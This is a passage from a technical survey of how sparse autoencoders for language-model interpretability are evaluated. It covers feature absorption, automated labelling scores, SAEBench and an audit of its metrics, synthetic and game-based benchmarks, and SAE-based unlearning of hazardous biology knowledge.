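| {a, d} | a | a and d | 1.5 |
| {a, a + d} | a | a + d | 1.0 |

Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the second looks better on a plot of reconstruction against L0. But its "animal" latent is inactive on dogs. If the data included more animals, someone who saw that latent fire on cats, horses and fish would naturally label it "animal" and have no reason to suspect that it excludes dogs.

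In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this *feature absorption*. A latent that seems to track a general feature sometimes fails to fire because a latent for a more specific one has absorbed the general feature's direction and fires instead. They proved that absorption lowers an SAE's loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another, as "dog" occurs only with "animal".

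The proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The "animal" latent has strength 1 on a cat and 1 − δ on a dog, and the "dog" latent has the direction d + δa. On a dog, they sum to (1 − δ)a + d + δa, which is a + d for every δ. Reconstruction stays perfect while the sparsity penalty falls, from 1.5λ to 1.0λ in the cat and dog example. The proof lets the decoder's columns vary in length. If they all have length one, as is usual, the penalty still falls, to about 1.2λ.

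Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general latent still fired at about two-thirds of its normal strength when both features were present.

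To look for absorption in real language models, the researchers used a general feature with known answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe to read the letter from the word's activation. One latent in a layer-3 SAE, number 6510, appeared to detect words that start with S, and did so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S-words caught, and 1 is perfect.)

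However, latent 6510 did not fire on "short". The model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly, so the information was in the activation. Latent 1085 fired on variants of "short" instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it had no significant effect.

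They turned this into a score:

absorption rate = (number of absorbed words) / (number of words the probe correctly assigns to the letter)

A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all of the SAE's main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent has by far the largest effect when ablated and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Since wider SAEs also tend to reconstruct better at a given L0, researchers who choose an SAE on that basis may get one with more absorption.

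The rate is probably an underestimate because it misses cases in which several latents absorb a feature together or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token and ablating latents on the original word has little effect. A bigger limitation is that the test covers spelling, which has an answer key. Absorption would matter most for something like a "deception" latent with unnoticed exceptions, and researchers have no answer key for deception.

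*Feature splitting*, which Anthropic researchers described in 2023, is a related but usually more benign effect. One latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger SAE, as when "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry". One Gemma Scope SAE, for example, had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. Both are easy to understand, whereas the exceptions that absorption creates look arbitrary.

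Chanin and colleagues detected splits by training a probe on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split if adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 clearly jumped when they added the second latent.

Later work continued to use both measures. SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests, includes an absorption score, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first-letter task and the 0.03 threshold to evaluate a new design.

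### Automated label scores

L0 and reconstruction leave out whether anyone can understand the latents. People can rate a few hundred, but not the 131,000 in a single large SAE. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an automated score in 2023, originally for neurons, and SAE researchers soon adopted it. It is known as *simulation*, and it works like this:

1. A language model reads passages that activate the latent, marked with the latent's strength on each token, and writes a short label.
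2. A language model that sees only the label and the unmarked text predicts the strength on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The JumpReLU paper used this method on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, with Google's Gemini Flash writing the labels and making the predictions. The three designs had similar average scores, and scores varied much more within each design than between designs. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the labels, so the score did not test the labels on new text. An SAE with random weights scored much lower, but still clearly above chance, a problem that later work examined.

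A simulation score can be high for a label that is much too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron feature, from the work of Bills and colleagues, that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because nearly every "stop" in the passages that activate the feature follows "don't" or "can't". The label would fail on "the bus stop", but a test built from activating passages rarely includes such phrases. The score therefore mostly rewards recall (the share of real firings that the label predicts) and gives too little weight to precision (the share of predicted firings that are real). Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as SAEs grew and their latents became more specific.

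Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the predictor was too expensive, so "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (Gao et al., 2024) tried labels made of short token patterns with wildcards, which a simple program can check against any text. With these labels, TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of standard latents and only slightly lower precision. However, the labels can express only very simple patterns.

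They also combined labels with loss by calculating each latent's strength from its token pattern alone, decoding the result, and splicing it into GPT-2 Small. This is a stricter test because the labels have to predict activations well enough for the language model to run on them. The patterns accounted for more of the model's performance than word pairs alone did, though far from all of it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention their own earlier attempt to run a model on activations predicted from written labels, which had mostly negative results.

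Later methods of scoring labels use easier tasks. In *detection*, the language model reads a label and a passage and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether the latent fires on them. These tests take less compute, and they include passages on which the latent is inactive, so a label like "any English text" will do badly. But if those passages are random, few will contain "stop", and the overly broad label about "stop" will still do well.

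### Frequent latents and the plain average

An SAE's label score is usually the unweighted average of its latents' scores. Smith and colleagues described a useless SAE that would score well on this measure. Most of its latents detect specific word pairs, which are easy to label. The rest, one for each dimension of the activation, pass the activation through and do all the reconstruction.

An SAE of this kind for GPT-2 Small could have 98,304 latents, of which 768 do the reconstructing. If those 768 score 0 and the word-pair latents all score 1, the unweighted average is 99 percent. Yet on any given token, 768 unreadable latents and at most one readable latent are active.

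The remedy is to weight each latent's score sᵢ by how often it fires, pᵢ:

weighted score = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + …)

In the example, this gives about 0.1 percent. It shows how readable the active latents are on a typical piece of text, which is a more natural thing to measure.

This example is artificial, and the problem would be obvious from its huge L0, but real SAEs have a mild form of the same problem. The JumpReLU paper found that some latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, and that these tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents. Seventy such latents would barely change an unweighted average over all latents, but if each fires on a tenth of all tokens, an average of seven will be active on each token.

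L0 also can't show whether some latents fire very often, because it equals the sum of all the latents' firing rates. Two latents that each fire on 25 percent of tokens add as much to L0 as one that fires on 50 percent and one that never fires. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of the firing rate, which removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

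Whether the new penalty improved the SAE depended on how they averaged the interpretability scores. The plain average showed no clear pattern. With frequency weighting, nearly all SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, and the penalty tended to help. Smith and colleagues were still unsure that it was an improvement, because the frequent latents might have a meaning nobody has worked out yet, or the penalty might just split each one into several rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret.

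### Scoring without written labels

A low label score can mean that the latent is meaningless, that the language model wrote a bad label, or that it used a good label badly. Paulo and Belrose tried to rule out the last two by not using labels. In their *intruder detection* test, the evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent to a similar degree, and must pick out the fifth. Guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The passages come from the latent's whole range of activity, including weak activations, which studies of the top examples miss.

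One study tested SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. On 56 latents, people picked the intruder, the passage that didn't activate the latent, 65 percent of the time. This rose to 78 percent when the other passages were among the latent's strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30. The people were the paper's authors, so outsiders might do worse. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs but were somewhat lower overall.

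In a variation, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so to a different degree. If the latent only marked whether a property was present, a model could find the odd one out only by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 percent of the time when four passages had the strongest activations and one had the weakest. So the meaning of many latents seems to change with how strongly they activate, which a single written label will usually miss.

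Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs much less compute, which checks whether a small text-embedding model places the activating passages close together. Most scores were near chance, and their correlation with human judgments was only 0.48, probably because the embeddings barely reflected which token had activated the latent.

Intruder detection is a cleaner test of whether a latent's examples have something in common. Random directions in BERT also passed that test in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, so a good score can't establish that the language model uses the latent.

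### How much the evaluation pipeline matters

Papers often compare label scores across SAEs even though the scores come from different texts, prompts and language models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. In each experiment, they scored about 250 latents from SAEs for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a latent's strongest activations occur only on the labeled concept. Then they changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of passages from it, the language model that writes the labels, or the wording of a label.

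For each change, they calculated a reliability figure, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. They count 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor. These are the figures for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
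| Label writer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The second row is the most worrying. A latent's simulation score on one set of passages was useless for predicting its score on another set drawn from the same collection. Some of the variation in the first row may be legitimate, since a latent for computer code should look different on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, two general collections dominated by web text. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

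Pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in every score than the SAE's design did, for both models. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7 percent. The design's largest share was 11 percent, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 50 percent.

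The low figure for design is ambiguous because van der Ben and colleagues compared only three designs, which may be about equally interpretable. Human raters found this in 2024 for a different set of three. Averages were also steadier than the scores of single latents. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections, though the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Comparing averages over many latents on the same texts may therefore still be informative. The scores are less reliable for picking individual latents, for instance to steer a model. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as often as expected by chance, or less.

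## From 2024: known-answer test beds, SAEBench and its audit

Since 2024, several groups have tested SAEs in settings where they know at least part of the correct answer. Results from some of these settings are much more likely to carry over to real language models than results from others.

### Chess and Othello

A language model trained on chess transcripts is given only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". To predict legal moves, it has to keep track of where the pieces are, which anyone can work out from the moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the board as an answer key. They studied two small models with 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and predicted a legal move 99.8 percent of the time. The other was trained on 20 million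 random but legal games of Othello.

The main answer key for chess has 768 properties, one for each combination of a square and a type of piece, such as "white knight on f3". The key for Othello has 128. The first score, *coverage*, treats every latent as a detector and looks for the best one for each property:

coverage = average over properties of (highest F1 of any latent)

The second score, *board reconstruction*, measures how much of the position the latents reveal together. The researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that predict some property with at least 95 percent precision. On 1,000 other games, they marked a property as present whenever one of its latents fired, and computed the F1 of the resulting board.

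| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from more than 500 SAEs for each game. Together, the latents capture most of the board, but few of them correspond to one piece on one square. Suppose a latent fires only when a king and a rook are where castling puts them. It would help reconstruct the board because it reliably indicates where both pieces are. But it would add little to coverage because it misses all the other positions with a king on that square. The linear probes show that the model's activations contain the information about single pieces, though the probes, unlike the SAEs, were trained with labels.

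SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the new scores than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the proxy metrics L0 and loss recovered.

The answer key describes the board, but the model may represent the same board differently. Earlier research had found that such models represent a piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as white or black. If researchers graded a latent for "my knight on f3" against "white knight on f3", it would look wrong in half of all positions. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's move. They could do this because the earlier research had shown how these models represent the board. Nobody would know which correction to make for a language model's concept of deception.

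The game models learned their features in training, so they are more realistic than made-up data. But they are small, and each is trained on only one game. The researchers also chose which properties to test, so an SAE might do badly on those and still capture something useful that wasn't tested.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made a similar answer key for vision models from pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly edited from solid to striped. They used labeled images to match each attribute to one or more latents, then checked whether the latents for "striped" switched on in the edited image and those for "solid" switched off. Of the scores they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the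 labels better but tended to respond less well to the edits, so medium-sized ones gave the best compromise.

### A supervised dictionary for one language task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied a real language model, GPT-2 Small, on the task that Wang and colleagues had analyzed, in which the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that occurs only once. They described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. Using these labels, they computed a *supervised dictionary* with one direction for each value of each attribute. The sum of the directions that apply to a prompt approximates the model's activation on that prompt.

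They put this dictionary and several SAEs through the same three tests:

1. Reconstruction. Replace activations in the circuit with their reconstructions, and check that the model can still do the task. Then do the reverse and keep only what the reconstruction missed, by replacing each activation x with (average activation) + (x − x̂). If the reconstruction captured what the task needs, performance should fall about as far as it does when the average alone replaces x.
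2. Control. Take a second prompt that differs in one attribute, say with "Anna" in place of "Mary". Subtract a few of the first prompt's active latents, add a few of the second's, and check whether the output changes as much as it would if the whole activation were swapped. The edit has to be small, because changing enough latents would work with any dictionary.
3. Interpretability. Check how closely each latent's firing matches a property such as "the repeated name is John".

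The control test picks latents by how well they control the model, regardless of what they mean. This is sensible because an SAE that divides up the information in an unexpected way can still pass.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, which shows that this model can be controlled by editing a few directions. If an SAE gives poor control, the fault therefore lies with the SAE. The SAEs found interpretable latents for the task but gave worse control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general web text.

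Makelov and colleagues also found two failures. When an activation contained two attributes and one was even slightly stronger, an SAE tended to learn only the stronger one. An SAE could also split an attribute with just two values, such as which name comes first, into many latents with no clear meaning. They reproduced both failures in toy models, so the problems may not be peculiar to this task.

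The supervised dictionary is not a strict ceiling for the SAEs, since an SAE could in principle find a better set of features than the three attributes. The larger limitation is that the method needs a list of attributes covering everything relevant to the task. Researchers had one here because others had already reverse-engineered the circuit. The comparison is therefore good evidence about SAEs on a well-understood task, but researchers mostly want SAEs for finding features that nobody has listed.

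### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, did without a language model altogether. They generate activations from 16,384 known features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The directions are nearly random, so they overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Each activation takes four steps:

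1. Draw the active features. The most common feature is active 40 percent of the time and the rarest 0.05 percent, and some features tend to occur together.
2. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time, much as "dog" requires "animal" and excludes "bird".
3. Draw a strength for each active feature, usually around 4 or 5. Within a tree, a child is stronger when its parent is.
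4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant.

About 34 features are active on average. The SAE receives only the resulting 768 numbers. It has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think SAEs for language models also always have fewer latents than there are true features.

They use two scores for how well an SAE recovers the features. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs every latent with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, and then

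MCC = average over pairs of |cosine similarity of latent and feature|

A perfect SAE scores 1, and a latent that points midway between two perpendicular features contributes 0.71. A useless SAE still scores above 0 because even a random direction has a similarity of roughly 0.15 with the nearest of so many features. The other score measures whether latents fire at the right times, by treating each one as a detector for its closest feature and averaging the F1 scores.

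Even the best design, the *Matryoshka* SAE, fell well short of perfect recovery, with an F1 of about 0.88. Its first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so do its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096, which encourages the SAE to put general features first. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the probes had labels and a separately tuned threshold for every feature, while a latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero.

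Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. *Matching Pursuit* SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs' explained variance rose while their MCC and F1 fell. These SAEs used the overlap between directions to build activations out of the wrong features. On a real language model, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

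Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum standard. SAEs struggle on it even though its features are linear directions by construction, so the common suggestion that a model's features may not be linear directions cannot explain their failures here. SAEs also struggled with the synthetic features in the study by Korznikov and colleagues. The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models, including the success of Matryoshka SAEs and the advantage of probes.

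A failure on this benchmark is stronger evidence about real networks than a success, because real networks may have kinds of structure that nobody has thought to include. But even a failure depends on guesses about the number of features and how strongly they are correlated. The synthetic data also has simpler geometry than a language model, where related concepts often have similar directions. In the synthetic data, the directions for siblings like "dog" and "bird" would be no closer than those for "dog" and "Tuesday".

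### The eight evaluations in SAEBench

In December 2024, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs on real language models. Without an answer key for the model's features, they settled for a variety of scores, each for a property that people might want in an SAE. The full version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*, has eight evaluations:

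| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE spliced in |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can tell from a label where a latent fires |
| Feature absorption | How often a first-letter latent fails because a more specific latent has taken over |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
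| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a given concept |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about something and leaves other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents cures a classifier of a bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, on topics such as the language of a text or a person's profession. It averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the property and texts without it. It trains a linear classifier on those latents alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. If accuracy is high with k = 1, a single latent tracks the property.

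RAVEL tests whether researchers can use an SAE to edit one fact in the model. For example, they might try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French:

1. Choose facts that the model already gets right, such as the country and language of Paris and of Tokyo.
2. Encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
3. Train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
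4. Decode the edited latents, put the result back into the model, and let it complete prompts about Paris.

The *cause* score is how often the country changes to Japan, and the *isolation* score is how often the language stays French. RAVEL's main score is the average of the two.

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a bias. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and train a linear classifier on male professors and female nurses only. It can do well by detecting gender. Next, find the latents most closely associated with gender, set the top 10 or 20 to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is the share of the damage that this repairs:

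SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

Here "unbiased accuracy" is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier gets 65 percent right on the balanced set, the unbiased one 95 percent, and the repaired one 74 percent, the SCR score is (74 − 65)/(95 − 65), or 0.30.

TPP extends this idea to data without a built-in bias. Train one probe for each of several professions, find the latents that matter most to the "nurse" probe, and set them to zero. Repeat for every profession, then compute

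TPP = (average accuracy lost by the targeted probe) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes)

If the targeted probes lose 20 percentage points on average and the others lose 2, TPP is 0.18.

SCR and TPP both set latents to zero because this tests whether the SAE has gathered a concept in one place more strictly than pushing a few latents to extreme values does. Extreme values can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over many other latents, but zeroing removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

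### Did better reconstruction carry over?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and ran the suite on them. The standard design had the worst loss recovered and also did worse than every newer design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so the work on better reconstruction helped to that extent. But most of the newer designs, which researchers had developed mainly to improve reconstruction further, were often hard to tell apart on the other scores.

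In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs were the best or nearly the best on five of the eight evaluations, although TopK SAEs and their close variant BatchTopK reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. A researcher who compared these designs only on reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected the one that did best on most of the other tests. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs grew with dictionary size and might disappear in small dictionaries.

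Some conclusions changed between the two versions of SAEBench. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that standard SAEs had less feature absorption than the newer designs. After they improved the training of the standard SAEs, these had the most absorption. The original result probably came from a large number of latents that never fired. There were also early signs that the scores were inconsistent. SCR and TPP are closely related, yet TPP usually rose with L0 while SCR was generally best at an L0 between 20 and 200, which the researchers found confusing.

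### Five requirements for a metric

David Chanin, a coauthor of both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, examined the scores themselves in May 2026. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, listed five requirements that a good metric should meet even if nobody knows the model's true features:

1. It should rise with the true quality of the SAE in settings where that quality is known.
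2. It should rise as an SAE trains.
3. It should give the same SAE the same score whatever random seed the evaluation uses.
4. It should differ between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates for a single SAE.
5. It should rank SAEs in the same order when researchers change a setting that shouldn't matter.

The audit covered automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing, an older one with 5 datasets and a newer one with 113. It left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a different kind of language model.

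### Running the same test again

For the third requirement, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The noise in the table below is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their average.

| Score | Average | Noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
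| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the difference to be statistically significant. This threshold is about 3.9 times the standard deviation. The difference between two scores varies √2 times as much as either score, and the usual 95 percent test multiplies that by 2.78 because only five runs were used to estimate the noise. For TPP, the threshold is nearly as large as the average score, so one run of each SAE can rarely show that one is better than the other. With 10 latents removed instead of 50, the noise in TPP was 39 percent.

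Van der Ben and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores are unreliable for single latents. SAEBench's automated interpretability score still has low noise because it averages over 1,000 latents, which cancels most of the noise. This low noise doesn't rule out a systematic error that affects every run.

### Scores during training

Chanin then trained four quite different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and ran the suite on snapshots taken throughout training. Most scores rose as training went on, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. TPP did rise when the test removed 10 or fewer. SCR at its standard setting of 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher using it could conclude that training was making the SAE worse.

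In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that SAEBench scores rose on average during training, but they tested different SAEs at a different layer. The second requirement is also more debatable than the others, because training might make an SAE worse in some respects. Karvonen and colleagues noted, for example, that feature absorption increases with training time. Absorption spreads a concept over more latents, which should make it harder to remove. An SCR score that falls during training is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

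Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare small variations on one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of the 34 scores differed between variants by more than chance could easily explain. Four were measures of reconstruction, two came from the larger version of sparse probing, and one was RAVEL's main score. On several other scores, including SCR at its standard setting, a different variant scored best for each training seed.

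The metrics also gave these variants different rankings. The average rank correlation between metrics was +0.08, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the four quite different SAEs it was +0.44. Even two versions of the same metric, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, had a correlation of −0.4. These figures are rough because each ranking covers only four SAEs. The rankings would also differ if the four variants were equally good, since there would be no true order to find. In either case, the choice of a best variant from one run would depend mostly on the random seed.

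### Correlation with known features

Because a steady score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check the scores against known features. The test included 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 levels) and a perfect dictionary, whose 4,096 latents had exactly the right directions and strengths. Chanin wrote synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, replacing questions such as "is this text in French?" with ones such as "is feature 1,347 active?"

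At its standard setting, which removes 10 latents, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Its rank correlation with MCC was +0.65 at that setting, but −0.15 when the test removed 100 latents and −0.64 when it removed 500. At 500, SCR tended to give higher scores to worse SAEs. This may be because a good SAE represents the unwanted concept with only one or two latents, so removing hundreds mostly destroys information that the classifier needs.

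TPP had almost no correlation with MCC at 10 latents (−0.03). The correlation was higher at 500 latents (+0.60), but at that setting TPP falls during training. Strangely, TPP correlated more strongly with MCC when the questions were about rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to have learned.

Sparse probing did best, with correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 for features that the SAEs could be expected to learn. It can identify a bad SAE but will have trouble distinguishing between decent ones. With 16 latents and questions about single features, nearly every SAE scored above 99 percent, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

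Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP and report the larger version of sparse probing by default. The case against SCR and TPP is strong because they failed in several independent ways. But some of the alternatives can't detect a faulty decoder. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE so that every latent was paired with the wrong one. Sparse probing barely changed (0.858 to 0.857) and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, because both use only the encoder. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Editing a model with an SAE requires a correct decoder, and apart from measures of reconstruction, RAVEL is the only evaluation Chanin recommends that would reveal the problem.

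The audit's training experiments used only one layer of one language model, and its check against known features used mainly one synthetic design. When Chanin varied that design, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each variation had only five SAEs. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so synthetic activations can't test them. A metric that meets all five requirements may still measure the wrong thing in a real model.

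### Weighting latents by dominance

An October 2026 proposal changes how researchers average the scores of individual latents. Smith and colleagues had already weighted latents by how often they fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead consider a latent's *dominance*, its share of the total activation on a token:

dominance = (latent's value) / (sum of all latents' values)

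They average this over many tokens, sort the latents into four equal groups from most to least dominant, and score each group separately. To score a latent, they give a language model its label and three passages on which its activation is low, medium and high. The model has to rank the passages by activation, and a random guess is right one time in six.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the language model ordered the passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap remained in several checks, including longer labels, different language models, and comparisons between latents that fire equally often. Zhang and Wang also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, so they could judge the latents without a language model. In these SAEs too, the dominant latents were less likely to correspond to a single concept.

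The effect seems real but small. About a third of the SAEs didn't show it, and it wasn't statistically significant for two of the seven designs. Reporting scores by group is still worthwhile because it takes little extra work.

The ordering task may be the more useful part of the proposal. In a test with 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared each correct label with a false one that swapped medium and high activation. Their method ranked the correct label higher all 80 times. Methods that only test whether a latent fires did so at most 22 times, because both labels predict firing in the same places.

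Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only how large a latent's value is, and a large value can have little effect on the output if later layers don't use that direction.

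## From late 2024: changing model behavior, compared with simple methods

If a latent stands for a concept, turning it up while the model runs should put that concept into the output, and removing it should remove the model's knowledge of the concept. In 2024, Anthropic researchers turned up one latent in their model Claude, which steered its responses toward the Golden Gate Bridge. One example doesn't show how often this works or whether a simpler method would work better. Researchers can measure both from the output alone, without knowing the model's true features.

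### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested removing knowledge from two small Google models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model that guesses gets a quarter of these right, so they kept only the questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B.

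One of Gemma-2B's latents fired on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, including the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting this latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer more than 99 percent of the time. Forcing it to about −20 wherever it fired, a value it can never take in normal use, made the model choose one particular wrong answer with the same confidence. This does not look like forgetting, since we might expect a model that had merely lost the knowledge to guess.

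The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping 10 or more latents to negative values removed about as many correct answers as RMU did. Clamping damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography more than RMU did, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs, or the way researchers intervene with them, would have to improve a lot to compete. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion.

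Farrell and colleagues also tried using the biology latents only to decide when to intervene, while pushing the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This worked much worse on Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the biology directions mattered there, but it worked just as well on Gemma-2B. In Gemma-2B, the biology latents may have served only to detect biology questions, after which any large disturbance would spoil the answer.

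### How AxBench tests steering

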